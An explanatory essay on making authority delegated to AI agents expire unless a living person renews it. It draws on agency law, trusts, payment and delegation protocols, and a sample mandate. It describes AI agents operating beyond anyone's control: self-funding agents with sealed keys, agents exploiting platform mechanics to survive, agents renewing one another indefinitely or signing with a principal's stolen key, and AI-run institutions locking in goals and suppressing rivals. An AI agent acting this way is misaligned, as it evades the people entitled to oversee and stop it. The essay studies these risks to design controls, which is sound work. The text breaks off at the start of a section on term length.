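# Sunset, renewal and reconfirmation rules for authority delegated to AI agents

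## Why an AI agent's authority might be made to expire

An AI agent is software, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It can search, write, buy, sell and negotiate. When a person or organisation authorises an agent to act for them over time with some discretion, they are its principal and it is their AI delegate. The delegate's mandate is the record of what it may do, for whom, within what limits and until when.

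Much human authority expires on a set date. Laws and public bodies with sunset clauses end unless lawmakers re-enact them, and drivers must apply again when their licences run out. Since 2024, a few legal scholars, security writers and campaigners have proposed similar limits for AI agents. In the fullest version, a mandate ends after a fixed term unless a living person (the renewer) reviews it and chooses to continue it. Such rules are new and almost untested for software, so most of what is known about how they work comes from older fields.

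### A delegate whose principal has died

Suppose Ruth owns shares and three small warehouses. Her AI agent rebalances the shares every month, negotiates leases with the tenants and hires repair firms. It has its own logins at her broker and bank, and its subscription comes out of the account that receives the rents. Ruth dies in March. Nothing in the arrangement depends on her being alive, so the agent rebalances the shares in April and signs a five-year lease in May, on terms she had approved in January.

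According to *Does power of attorney end at death*, a guide by the law firm Keystone Law, legal control of a person's property passes at death to the estate's personal representative, the executor or administrator who manages what the person left. Ruth's executor is her brother, who finds the brokerage account in June and has never heard of the delegate. By then, the delegate has been managing the account for three months, even though legal control passed to her brother when she died.

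Ruth's bank will probably freeze the account once it hears of the death, and the subscription will then fail. Some agents don't depend on a person's bank account. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that trade or sell analysis, collect the proceeds in their own cryptocurrency wallets, and spend them on the computing that keeps them running. Sealed hardware can hold an agent's keys so that even the person who deployed the agent cannot extract them or sign in its place. That work and *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) are speculative designs, but both draw on Spore.fun, a live system launched in 2024 whose agents hold wallets and pay for their own computing. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, points out in the interview *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024) that a person can also buy ten years of computing in advance,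 as one reserves a domain name, after which "whoever got it started might be long gone".

A delegate like Ruth's can operate either under revocation, where it acts until someone decides to stop it, or under expiry, where it stops on a set date unless someone decides to continue it. The choice determines whether the delegate keeps acting after that date if no one makes a decision.

Either default will produce mistakes. Revocation leaves some unwanted delegates running, while expiry shuts down some that are still wanted, which is called an accidental lapse. But an accidental lapse is noticed sooner. A living principal whose delegate stops paying invoices will hear about it within days, whereas Ruth, who has the best reason to complain about her delegate, is dead. Revocation also depends on someone else being able to step in. Her brother would have to know that the delegate exists and hold the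 credentials to shut it off, and in June he has neither the knowledge nor the credentials. Expiry would stop the delegate even if nobody knew about it.

Expiry is a problem when the principal is incapacitated. A principal in a coma cannot renew her agent's authority, and an agent that pays her care home is most useful to her then. A rule that lets only the principal renew would fail her, so the choice of who can renew matters at least as much as the expiry date.

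### What agency law provides

The law has long dealt with agents whose principals die. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out rules from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard American summary of the case law. It defines an agent as a person who consents to act on a principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. The agent has actual authority while reasonably believing that the principal wants the act done. The principal's death ends that authority only once the agent has notice of the death. Loss of capacity ends it when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. A change of circumstances also ends it if the agent should conclude from the change that the principal would no longer agree.

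Apparent authority, the power to bind a principal that rests on what outsiders reasonably believe, can outlast actual authority. It continues until their belief stops being reasonable. An expiry date that counterparties could read would presumably end it sooner, since a tenant who has seen that an agent's mandate ended in April can hardly rely on it in May.

Courts and legislatures have disagreed about what happens when an agent acts after the principal has died but before the news arrives, as Ruth's delegate does in signing the lease. Under the previous Restatement, quoted in *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*, death ended the agent's authority without notice, subject to some exceptions. In *Weber v. Bridgman* (1889), a New York court applied a harsh version of this rule, holding that the agent's act was void even though the other party had no notice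 of the principal's death. The Philippine Supreme Court started from a similar rule in May 2025 but recognised exceptions from the civil code, according to a summary by Alburo Alburo and Associates Law Offices. In California, by contrast, a good-faith deal with an agent binds the dead principal's heirs if the other party did not actually know of the death, under a provision reproduced by FindLaw (2026).

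Ruth's tenant would lose his lease under the 1889 rule but would probably keep it in California, if a court treated the delegate as her agent at all. Her February trades are an easier case, because a Michigan court held in *In re Capuzzi Estate* in 2004 that a principal's death does not revoke what the agent had already completed.

A durable power of attorney is a written grant of authority designed to survive the principal's loss of capacity, but not the principal's death. The Utah Code's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* (2024) lets the agent keep acting "notwithstanding a lapse of time" since the signing, unless the document provides otherwise. A human agent's authority there therefore continues by default until an event such as revocation or death ends it, and a principal who wants an expiry date has to write one in.

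Even under that default, Utah's statute ends an agent's authority when the agent dies, becomes incapacitated or resigns, and ordinarily when someone files to dissolve the agent's marriage to the principal. Because human agents age and die, even a forgotten power of attorney eventually ends. Applying the default unchanged to an AI agent would remove most of the events on the agent's side that end a forgotten authority, since software does not age, resign or divorce. A fixed term is one way to make sure the authority still ends.

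A trust can continue after the person who created it becomes incapacitated or dies. That person hands property to a trustee, who manages it for beneficiaries. In some American states, the arrangement can now last for centuries or forever, a change that the American Law Institute judged ill advised, as Waggoner reports in *Curtailing Dead-Hand Control* (2010). Supervision has made trusts tolerable. In *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, Crawford (2026) argues that the old requirement of a beneficiary was always a means of enforcement, because it ensured that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. This is harder to ensure in trusts for purposes or animals. The extreme case is a trust for the perpetual upkeep of an AI companion, which Crawford thinks the law most likely permits already.

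An AI delegate fits none of these arrangements neatly. The Restatement's agent is a person who consents, and Kleinberger (2011), an agency law textbook, states that a machine or computer program "cannot be an agent". The rule about notice then has no agent to apply to. If the delegate reads Ruth's email and a letter of condolence arrives, it is unclear whether an agent has had notice of her death or a program has only processed text. A trustee must likewise be a person or company that a court can give orders to. *AI Agents are not ready* also points out that the pairing of one principal with one agent does not fit, because developers, hosts and tool providers all shape what the software does alongside the user.

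Scholars have drawn different lessons from the poor fit between agency law and AI agents. Kolt (2026) uses agency law to identify problems that AI agents raise, including discretion and loyalty, but shows that the conventional remedies have limits. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against applying agency law directly to software and propose treating it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. One fairly clear requirement of that specification is that authority should end soon after the principal loses the ability to control it. Human agents meet this requirement by stopping when they learn of the loss. If that news never reaches an AI agent, an expiry date on its authority can meet the requirement approximately, after some delay.

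### The arguments for expiry

Instructions go stale, even when the person who gave them is still alive. Trust law provides a bad example in dead-hand control, the hold that a dead person's instructions keep over living people or property. A review in Jotwell describes the "dead hand paradox" of the scholars Pennell and Weisbord, in which the more closely the creator of a trust tries to control it from the grave, the less likely the trust is to achieve what the creator wanted. For example, the creator may have ordered that shares never be sold in a company that later goes under. An AI delegate can adapt better than a written instruction can, which weakens the point somewhat, but it adapts in pursuit of a goal that somebody set, and that goal may itself be stale.

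Other people's software also changes the conditions a delegate operates in. Zittrain describes two Amazon booksellers who each left a pricing rule running. One priced its used copy of a book 1 per cent below the rival copy, and the other priced its copy about 30 per cent above. Each rule was sensible alone, but together they raised the price by nearly 29 per cent each round, until a book worth perhaps $20 was listed at about $2.4 million.

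Expiry would have helped in that story, but not enough. At one round a day, the climb takes about 46 days, so a thirty-day term would have stopped it at around $39,000. Expiry suits slow drift and abandonment, but fast errors need spending caps and alarms.

A second argument for expiry is that the person who delegated the authority may no longer be able to correct the delegate. While Ruth lives, she can look at a lease, dislike it and tell the delegate so. After she dies, she can't point out where the delegate has misjudged her wishes. A very good model of Ruth might still predict her views on cases she never met, but that answers only part of the objection. Her brother inherits responsibility for the property, and he may have good reasons to want something Ruth would not have wanted. Renewal gives a living person the right to say so at a fixed time, without first having to prove that the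 delegate has misbehaved.

Expiry could also limit how much wealth an AI agent accumulates. Estates normally break up as heirs divide them, spend them and quarrel. A delegate that earned 4 per cent a year after inflation and paid nothing out would multiply the capital under its control about fiftyfold in a century. It could also outwait anyone who needed to make a deal before retiring. If many such delegates existed, systems that answer to no living person could hold a growing share of bargaining power. Catanzaro (2024) fears something close to this in *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, a "techno-feudal Necrocracy" of inalienable property and extreme concentration of wealth.

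There are reasons to doubt that agents would accumulate assets indefinitely. Ruth's delegate has no claim to keep her assets, and her executor can take them back once he finds them, so lasting accumulation would need a deliberate structure such as a perpetual trust or an agent with its own sealed wallet. Some agents also fail to survive in markets. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* reports that a study of Spore.fun recorded extinction as well as survival. But the study also recorded opportunistic exploitation of platform mechanics, so the agents that survive may be the ones best at surviving, whether or not they are useful to people.

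Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman carry the worry to its extreme in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and argue that it would make institutions feasible that pursue fixed goals for millions of years, plausibly trillions. The argument has three steps:

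- **Preserving the goals.** A trained AI system is digital, so error-correcting codes and copies in many places can keep it intact. Unlike a written constitution, it can also give a judgment on situations that its founders never imagined.
- **Carrying them out.** Human officials have desires of their own. An institution staffed by AI would avoid that, and if its working systems seemed to drift, it could start up the original and ask what the founders' values required, or take a majority vote among many copies.
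- **Fending off disruption.** An institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could keep watch on possible rivals and suppress them cheaply.

The three authors regard the first and last steps as solid and the middle one as less certain, since nobody yet has a reliable way to give AI systems chosen goals. They claim that such institutions are feasible, not that they are likely. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill argues that people have had limited power over the future because they die, cannot determine the next generation's values, and cannot set up institutions that reliably represent their goals afterwards. Death has been a "natural brake" on entrenched values and power. If an institution used AI to enforce its founder's goals, the founder's death might no longer limit their influence.

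The risk of lock-in has less bearing on an ordinary mandate than it first seems to. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which indicates that the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if nobody aged, so death may not be the main limit on how long dictators rule. An institution strong enough to dominate the world could also ignore its own expiry date. Lock-in is therefore a reason to establish the habit of renewal early, while courts and banks can still enforce it, but a poor reason to choose any particular term for Ruth's delegate. The paper also acknowledges the value of some lasting commitments, such as basic rights, and suggests that an institution might well be stable against "everything except for a few endorsed sources of change". Periodic renewal by living people would be one such source.

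### The proposals so far

Zittrain first made his case in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 2 July 2024, "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", and then in the October interview. He models his proposal on the "time to live" carried by every internet packet, a count of the hops it may still make between routers. Routers discard packets with no hops left, so that misdirected packets cannot circle for ever. Zittrain wants agents to stop in a similar way after a certain number of steps, until a human restarts them. Each agent would carry its limit as a label, and one that declared a million steps would invite suspicion. A second label, something like a number plate, would let the authorities trace an agent to the person behind it.

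A step limit doesn't fix how long an agent's authority lasts, though. Ruth's delegate does so little in a month that, under a generous limit, its authority could outlast her executor. A mandate can also include an expiry date, which would end the delegate's authority sooner, while the step limit would stop a very active agent before a yearly renewal came due.

Desai and Riedl think that people with such fears overlook how software already works. An agent reaches a shop or a bank through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that the shop or bank agrees to accept, and it can refuse anything else. This safeguard works well against a rogue order for a thousand pizzas, one of the interview's examples, but is less effective against the orphaned delegate, whose requests are all well formed and whose credentials still work.

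Catanzaro, who teaches law at St. Thomas University in Florida, approaches the problem through property law. In his article, he asks lawmakers to reconsider their retreat from the rule against perpetuities, the old limit on how long a dead owner's wishes can tie up property. He argues that those who relaxed the rule did not foresee technology that could carry out a person's intentions after death. His remedy would restrict the arrangements that let the dead keep control, but it would not require anyone to renew an agent's authority.

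*Australian AI agents need expiration dates, not just permissions*, an August 2026 opinion piece in Cyber Daily, proposes an "authority lease" that permits an agent to do a defined job for a defined period. The authority then ends unless a named human owner revalidates it. The lease records the owner; a narrow purpose in ordinary language; the systems, data and actions available to the agent; the expiry or review date; and the evidence required for renewal. It is meant to address drift inside companies, where pilot projects turn into infrastructure and teams inherit workflows they did not design. The piece suggests a trial on three agents with thirty-day leases and a short set of renewal questions, but reports no results. It does not discuss principals who die, though an owner who has left the firm poses much the same problem.

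The most demanding proposal comes from an advocacy page, *Dead Man's Switch Autonomous Agents*. In its example, a founder named Alice instructs her agent to act if she goes seven days without signalling that she is alive. A week after she dies, the agent locks employees out of the company's systems, moves company funds into escrow and publishes confidential documents. The page would require a living person, such as an executor or authorised officer, to sign for each such act. If no such person had been designated, the system would have to enter a safe state. Under this rule, Ruth's delegate would stop at its first trade after her death rather than at the end of a term, provided that a key she had left behind could not supply the signature.

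The page bases its case on the claim that the law of the physical world is clear, because the dead cannot act and a living executor or trustee always answers for carrying out their instructions. Under the Restatement, however, a human agent who has not heard of the principal's death keeps actual authority. The underlying point still holds, because that agent is alive and can be sued. Adam Schiavi, a physician and bioethicist, makes a related argument in a 2026 Undark opinion piece, *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*. He wants every AI agent to have a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorised its scope, can pause it at will and remains answerable for what it does. His scheme sets no time limit, so it would leave open what happens when the human-of-record dies.

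Of these proposals, only Catanzaro's appeared in a scholarly journal, and it is among those that do not call for renewal. Zittrain is a scholar, but he made his argument in a magazine and a podcast. The authority lease and the human-of-record come from opinion pieces, and the signature rule comes from a campaign.

None of them appears to have become law. American law on AI agents was still unsettled in June 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), though a recent California statute bars defendants from asserting that AI caused the harm. The firm expects courts and regulators generally to hold the people and companies behind an agent responsible for what it does. In Ruth's case, the candidates are her estate, managed by a brother who had never heard of the delegate, and the company that sold her the subscription.

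## Deciding what expires and who may renew it

An end date in Ruth's arrangement could apply to any of four things: the software itself, its general authority to act for her, the separate powers she gave it, or the logins and keys it uses to exercise those powers.

### What the end date applies to

Ending the software's existence means stopping the program and deleting its memory. That suits an agent that keeps its keys in sealed hardware and pays for its own computing, since cutting off the computing may be the only way to stop it. It would do damage in the case of Ruth's delegate, because her brother needs the delegate's memory in June to see which tenants have paid and what the roofer promised.

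Ending the general authority leaves the program intact but takes away its right to act for Ruth. One date covers everything, and a tenant or broker could look it up. But software does not stop when a legal right ends. Bucci and Lu distinguish authority (the right to act) from capability (the technical means) in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group. They warn that systems without access controls act to the limits of their capability. If Ruth's broker ignored the expiry date, her delegate would keep trading without authority.

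The broker can enforce the date by letting the delegate's credentials expire. A 2026 Internet-Draft from the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, describes one token that identifies the agent and a separate, short-lived token that lets it use a particular capability. The sample identity token lasts an hour. But software often replaces such tokens without asking anyone, so a new credential is no evidence that Ruth still wants the delegate.

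It makes sense to give each power its own end date because some powers can do much more harm unattended than others. An agent that reads the rent ledger can do little harm, while one that signs a lease binds the property for years. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, an economic analysis of agents that work inside people's accounts, argue that permission for one task should not become a general licence. An agent allowed to compare products should not automatically be able to pay for them. The power to hire other agents should probably expire first, since it passes some of Ruth's authority to agents she is unlikely to check.

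A credential should expire no later than the power it serves, and a power no later than the general authority. The program itself should end last, once somebody has its records.

### Five designs compared

Suppose Ruth had granted her mandate in January for one year. The table shows what would happen under five designs if she died in March, and if she were alive but had forgotten about the mandate.

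| Design | Ruth dies in March | Ruth is alive but forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Full expiry | The delegate acts until the end date, then stops entirely | Everything stops, including insurance payments |
| Expiry of the riskiest powers only | Leases and trades stop early; invoices and bookkeeping continue | She must renew before the next lease or trade |
| Gradual reduction of powers | Spending limits fall in steps to zero | She may notice the tighter limits before the delegate stops |
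| Continuation with reminders and a right to opt out | The delegate continues, and the reminders go to a dead woman's inbox | Nothing changes |
| Expiry on an event | The delegate stops once news of the death reaches whoever controls its access | Nothing changes |

Full expiry is the easiest rule to explain, and it also ends the authority of a delegate everyone has forgotten. But it treats the authority to pay the warehouse insurance the same as the authority to sign a lease. The renewer must renew everything or nothing, and may approve it all to keep the part she needs.

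Expiring only the riskiest powers avoids that, provided someone can identify them. Zhang and Xu list actions that they think should need separate confirmation each time, including irreversible transfers, legally binding submissions, changes to security settings, account recovery, and messages that materially affect other people. The same list would work equally well for choosing which powers end early. But powers that are harmless separately can be risky together. A delegate that can read Ruth's email can often reset her passwords, and many small share trades can change her portfolio as much as one large trade. Powers outside the list also never expire, so a delegate could keep its access to a woman's correspondence after she dies.

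Under gradual reduction, a spending cap might fall from $5,000 a month to $1,000 and then to nothing unless someone renews it. The Internet Computer, an online network whose members vote on its rules, reduces inactive members' voting power in a similar way. The reduction has to be triggered by the lack of a renewer, but some technical designs reduce powers for a different reason. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) describes a trust score that falls when an agent behaves abnormally and eventually suspends the agent until the user reauthorises it. Ruth's delegate behaves after her death exactly as it did before, so its score would stay high. Partial powers also cause problems. For example, a delegate might pay a roofer's deposit one month and lack the limit to pay the balance the next.

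Corporate voting provides an example of delegated authority that continues with reminders. A proxy is a shareholder's authorisation for someone else to vote her shares. Under American rules, it ordinarily covers only one meeting, so the company must ask again for the next. In September 2025, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission told Exxon Mobil that they would not object to a programme of standing voting instructions. An individual investor who enrols has her shares voted as the board recommends at every meeting, either on all matters or on all except contested board elections and major transactions such as mergers. She receives a reminder each year, can leave at any time without charge, and can override the instruction by voting herself.

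The argument for this arrangement is that many small investors never vote, and a standing instruction at least counts a preference they once expressed. But investors don't have to answer the reminder, so their silence doesn't show whether they still agree or have died. If Ruth had enrolled, her shares would presumably have gone on supporting the board until her broker heard of her death or her brother sold them. Inertia also benefits the party that designed the default, since the only standing instruction on offer supports the board. With an AI delegate, that party would be the company selling the subscription. A right to opt out is easier to defend for a vote on one company's agenda than for a delegate that can commit someone's property, because a standing voting instruction leaves no discretion to misuse.

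An expiry event can match the reason for ending the authority more closely than any date does. Completion of a task is the simplest event to use, because the delegate or its counterparty can usually observe it. Death is unambiguous, but news of it may take months to arrive. Incapacity is harder still to establish, because it can come and go, medical information is private, and a court finding takes time. An event rule therefore also needs a fallback expiry date in case nobody reports the event.

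The best arrangement for Ruth combines three of the designs. The powers to sign, trade and hire would expire early, the whole mandate would expire later, and reliable news of death or incapacity would end both sooner. Reminders would supplement the expiry dates.

### How technical standards write the time limit

Engineers have already built end dates into several ways of authorising agents. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that works on replacing passwords, writes that today's payment infrastructure assumes a human at the checkout and offers little support for "persistent, machine-readable consent". Google has given the alliance its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which could fill this gap. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, a working group will draw on AP2 and a Mastercard framework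 to write specifications for payments by agents.

AP2 uses "mandate" narrowly, to mean a signed file that authorises a purchase or a payment. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who wants an agent to buy something in her absence approves an open mandate, which sets conditions such as acceptable items, shops and price. She approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen run by deterministic code with no language model. When the agent finds a match, it uses its own key to sign a closed mandate for that one purchase. The shop and the payment companies check that the closed mandate satisfies the open one.

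AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* recommends giving an open mandate the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. Open mandates in its examples last one hour. But the expiry field is optional, and so is the maximum number of payments in a payment mandate that allows repeated payments. A mandate for monthly payments with neither limit would satisfy the format and never end. The documentation advises developers to limit how long mandates stay active and to notify the user, even when the agent is working alone.

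AP2 has no renewal step. When a mandate expires, the shopping agent can draft a new one and present it for approval, so an agent whose authority has ended can write the terms of its own extension. The specification does not cover delegation from one agent to another. It also allows the company providing the agent to sign the mandate with its own key after obtaining the user's consent. A shop that receives such a mandate has the company's assurance that the user agreed, but not the user's signature.

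A renewal rule could be added to AP2 without a redesign, because developers can define new conditions for mandates. One such condition could be that an eligible person has renewed the mandate within the past 90 days. AP2 requires shops and payment companies to treat any condition they do not recognise as failed, so a shop that did not recognise the renewal rule would refuse the purchase or ask for the user to be involved. This is safe, but it would make such mandates nearly useless until many shops supported the rule.

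*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on OAuth 2.0, the protocol by which people let one app use their account in another. In its design, the agent carries a delegation token that the user signs and that links to separate tokens identifying the user and the agent. The delegation token should specify "validity conditions, such as expiration time or revocation endpoints". A revocation endpoint is an address where a service can check whether the user has cancelled the delegation, so a token could meet this description without an end date. Ruth's token would then stay valid until someone cancelled it. South and colleagues point out that OAuth was designed to keep granting access while the user is away. A system built on that assumption would not distinguish a user who has died from one who is offline for the evening.

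*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a framework by two Huawei researchers, includes time-limited delegation as one of six types. The others are full delegation, delegation of selected powers, conditional delegation, delegation that can pass along only a fixed number of agents, and delegation that several people must approve. The framework stores these relationships as a graph and consults it at each request. In the worked example, a user, Bob, delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent can open a folder only while Bob may view the folder, his delegation is valid, and the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation.

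Every agent's access must trace back to a person who has access herself, so if Ruth's broker removed her from the account, her delegate and every agent it had hired would lose access together. If Ruth died, somebody would still have to tell the broker. Temporal delegation, as Ibrahim and Li define it, checks the time of a request against a start or end time, but not whether the person at the start of the chain is alive.

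Nelson's protocol comes closest to a renewal rule. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit and which is not a standard. The user authorises an agent by signing a receipt, which must include a start time and an end time. An independent timestamp, not the agent's own clock, determines whether that period has passed. The user reviews the scope, the dates and the operator's instructions before signing, and no agent may act until a public log has recorded the signed receipt. If the receipt is tied to a particular model, an update by the model's provider can force the user to authorise the agent again. Once the end time passes, only a newly signed receipt can restore the authority.

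The end time can still be any date, even one decades away. The protocol also identifies the user by her private key. If Ruth's brother signed with her key, nobody could tell his signature from hers. If he signed with his own, the receipt would have no designated field to show why his key is now valid for her property. The protocol's Internet-Draft was due to expire on 22 November 2026, since such drafts are valid for at most six months unless someone updates them.

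EMVCo, the technical body behind chip-card specifications, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. The framework would let the companies handling a payment see what the consumer authorised the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Neither that information nor an expiry field can show whether the consumer still wants it done, so the mandate also has to name who may renew it.

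### Who may renew

Whoever renews a delegation needs a legal right to make decisions about the property or business that the delegate handles. Bucci and Lu trace such rights to a role, a contract, a legal instrument or a recognised relationship such as parenthood, and note that credentials usually record the permission but not its conditions. A renewal should therefore record who signed and what entitled that person to sign.

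While Ruth is alive and capable, she is the obvious person to renew the delegate. She may want to name a successor in the mandate, but what the successor can do depends on whether Ruth has lost capacity or died. If she loses capacity, a friend who holds her durable power of attorney can renew the delegate within the limits of that document. When she dies, the right to renew passes to her executor, even if the mandate names the friend as successor. Naming the friend is still useful because the friend would at least know that the delegate exists.

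The executor has the right to renew, but only temporarily. His job is to collect what Ruth owned, pay her debts and pass on the rest, so a renewal for more than a few months would be hard to justify, and none should outlast the distribution of the estate. Weeks or months may also pass before a court confirms his appointment, and until then there may be nobody with clear authority to keep the delegate in place.

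If Ruth loses capacity without having signed a power of attorney, a court may appoint someone to act for her. Many American states separate the guardian, who makes personal decisions, from the conservator, who manages property, although the names vary. The person who decides where Ruth lives may have no right to renew an agent that trades her shares. The mandate should therefore give the right to renew to whoever the court puts in charge of her property. That person should produce the court order, since it may limit their powers. If Ruth recovers and the court restores her rights, the right to renew returns to her.

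Stopping a delegate is much easier to justify than continuing it. Ruth's brother could reasonably be allowed to pause the delegate on the day she dies, before any court has appointed him, because a mistaken pause can usually be reversed. Continuing the delegate commits the estate's money, so that should wait until he has proved his authority.

Unlike a person's mandates, a company's do not end on death or incapacity, and the company can outlast every employee who understood why it set up the delegate. It therefore has to rely almost entirely on the expiry date to end them. The renewer should be a named officer whose post gives them authority over the delegate's work, such as a finance director for an agent that pays suppliers. If the officer leaves, the right to renew should pass to their successor in the post, and the departure should prompt an early renewal. Naming only the post would let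 the mandate continue while the post is vacant, but if only the person is named, nobody can renew it after they resign. A mandate can also be set to end on dissolution, insolvency or a sale of the business. Some owners may create companies to avoid expiry, which calls for separate safeguards.

Heirs' interests can conflict with those of the dead principal. Ruth may have told her delegate to keep rents low for long-standing tenants, while her heirs would rather evict them and sell. Once she has died, her instructions to the delegate should not settle the matter. If she wanted to bind her heirs, she could have used a will or a trust, which courts know how to interpret and limit. Her executor owes duties to creditors and beneficiaries under those documents, and has no further duty to follow what her software predicts she would have wanted.

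The opposite danger is an heir who keeps the delegate running for his own benefit. Ruth's brother might renew it and have it lease him a warehouse cheaply, so that the lease appears to come from Ruth's own trusted agent. Anyone who stands to gain personally from a deal should need a second signature from someone who does not. Ibrahim and Li's group delegation, which is valid only if a set number of people approve it, could enforce this technically. It would also give each heir a veto. An heir who wanted a quick sale could refuse to renew the power to order repairs and let the buildings decay. A neutral person, such as the estate's lawyer, could break the deadlock, or a court could if enough money were at stake.

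Finally, another AI might sign the renewal. Ruth might have a second agent that manages her subscriptions and treats the delegate as one of them. Bucci and Lu hold that an automated system cannot create authority and can exercise only what a principal has granted. If two agents could renew each other, both could continue forever through properly signed renewals.

Nelson's rule for sub-delegation prevents this. When one agent authorises another, the second agent's period must fall within the first agent's, and its permitted actions must be strictly fewer. Let *T*₀ be the end date that the human signed, and *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on the end dates along the chain. Then *T*₀ ≥ *T*₁ ≥ *T*₂, and agents cannot renew one another past *T*₀. An AI could safely renew a lesser agent within those limits, or prepare the renewal papers for Ruth, but it should not be able to move *T*₀. However, an agent that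 has obtained Ruth's private key can sign as Ruth, and the rule would not detect it.

### Proving that a living person agreed

A digital signature shows that someone, or something, used a particular private key on a particular document, but not when. Ruth could sign ten years of renewals in one afternoon and leave them with her delegate to submit one by one. A service can prevent this by sending a fresh random number at each renewal and requiring the signature to cover it, because a signature made in advance could not include the number. This proves only that the key was used recently, so an agent that has the key would still pass the check.

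Passkeys make it harder for an agent to impersonate Ruth. The key stays on her phone, which uses it only after a successful fingerprint, face or PIN check. The service receives confirmation that someone passed the check, but not who it was. A relative who knows the PIN could renew for her, and so could a carer who holds her finger to the sensor while she is unconscious. AP2's trusted surface addresses a different weakness by keeping the language model away from the consent screen and the provider's signing key. It still relies on the company that runs the screen to ask the right person.

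South and colleagues suggest linking delegation to verified identity or to a personhood credential, which proves that someone is a real person without revealing who they are. A personhood credential alone is not enough for renewal. It would exclude an AI that had no access to one, but any stranger with a credential could pass, and people could lend or sell theirs. Matching an identity document to a live video of the holder's face shows who is present, unless a forged document or a convincing synthetic video defeats the check. It does not show that they have any right to renew Ruth's mandate.

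A certified copy of the executor's appointment shows that a court gave him control of the estate. It may be out of date if the court has since removed him, and it does not prove that the man presenting it is the executor. A notary can compare the papers with his identity document and watch him sign, but this is slower and more expensive, and it relies on the notary's honesty and care.

None of these methods shows that the renewer understood the mandate or signed freely. Frequent checks can make understanding less likely. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users who face too many requests approve them without reading. It therefore makes sense to accept a passkey for small, reversible powers and require personal appearance only for large powers and any change of renewer. Ruth might tolerate seeing a notary once a year, but she would soon stop using a delegate that required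 it every week.

### A sample mandate

Ruth could have signed the mandate below in January 2026, two months before her death. All names are invented, and the periods are illustrative. Under it, her delegate could still have rebalanced the shares in early April if nobody had reported her death, but it could not have signed the lease in May. Her brother would have received a reminder about the delegate in March instead of discovering it in June.

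| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Principal | Ruth Adler, owner of three warehouses on Mill Road and a brokerage account ending in 4471. |
| AI delegate | The agent called Steward, account 20817, which Fernhill Agents Inc. runs for Ruth. |
| Purpose | Keep the warehouses let, insured and in repair, and keep the shares close to the mix Ruth chose on 10 January 2026. |
| Start and final end date | The mandate starts on 10 January 2026 and ends on 9 January 2027. |
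| Powers that last the full year | Read the rent account, send invoices and keep the books. Pay insurance, property tax and utilities, up to $3,000 a month in total. |
| Powers that end on 9 April 2026 | Trade shares, up to $20,000 a month. Hire repair firms, up to $2,000 a job. Sign leases of one year or less with tenants whom Ruth has approved by name. |
| Other agents | Steward may use another agent only to book a repair. That agent's authority ends when the repair firm finishes, and no later than 9 April 2026. |
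| Forbidden acts | Steward may not borrow money, sell a building, change Ruth's passwords or recovery details, or renew any part of this mandate. |
| Credentials | Steward has its own logins, separate from Ruth's. They last one day at a time, and the bank and broker stop replacing them when the power they serve ends. |
| Events that end the mandate early | Fernhill receives reliable notice that Ruth has died, a doctor's letter or court order shows that she cannot manage her property, or she sells the last warehouse. |
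| Change of model | If Fernhill changes the AI model behind Steward, the powers to trade, hire and sign stop until Ruth reconfirms them. |
| Renewer while Ruth is capable | Ruth. |
| Renewer if Ruth loses capacity | Her friend Miriam Cole, under the durable power of attorney that Ruth signed on 5 January 2026. If a court puts someone else in charge of Ruth's property, that person replaces Miriam. |
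| Renewer after Ruth's death | Her brother Daniel Adler, once a court confirms him as executor, for up to three months at a time. If the court appoints someone else, that person replaces Daniel. |
| Who may stop Steward | Ruth, Miriam or Daniel, acting alone, at any time and without giving a reason. |
| Conflicts of interest | A renewer who would personally gain from a deal needs the signature of Ruth's lawyer, Helen Park, before Steward may make it. |
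| Proof needed to renew | Ruth uses the passkey on her phone, on a screen that Steward cannot operate. Once a year she also signs before a notary. Anyone else signs before a notary, with an identity document and the power of attorney or a court paper issued in the past 60 days. |
| Reminders | Fernhill writes to Ruth, Miriam and Daniel 30 days and 7 days before each end date. |
| If nobody renews | Each power stops at midnight on its end date. When the whole mandate ends, early or on time, Steward may pay only insurance and utilities for 30 days, and Fernhill sends its records to Ruth, or to whoever then controls her property. |
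| Public check | Tenants, banks and repair firms can see Steward's current powers and their end dates at Fernhill's status page, without seeing Ruth's accounts. |
| Signature | Ruth Adler, 10 January 2026, before the notary James Obi. |

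## Choosing how long a mandate lasts

Ruth's sample mandate gave her delegate three months' authority to trade and sign leases and a year's authority to keep the books, but it included no reason for either figure. A mandate's term can be based on the length of a task, the length of human lives, or the calendar.

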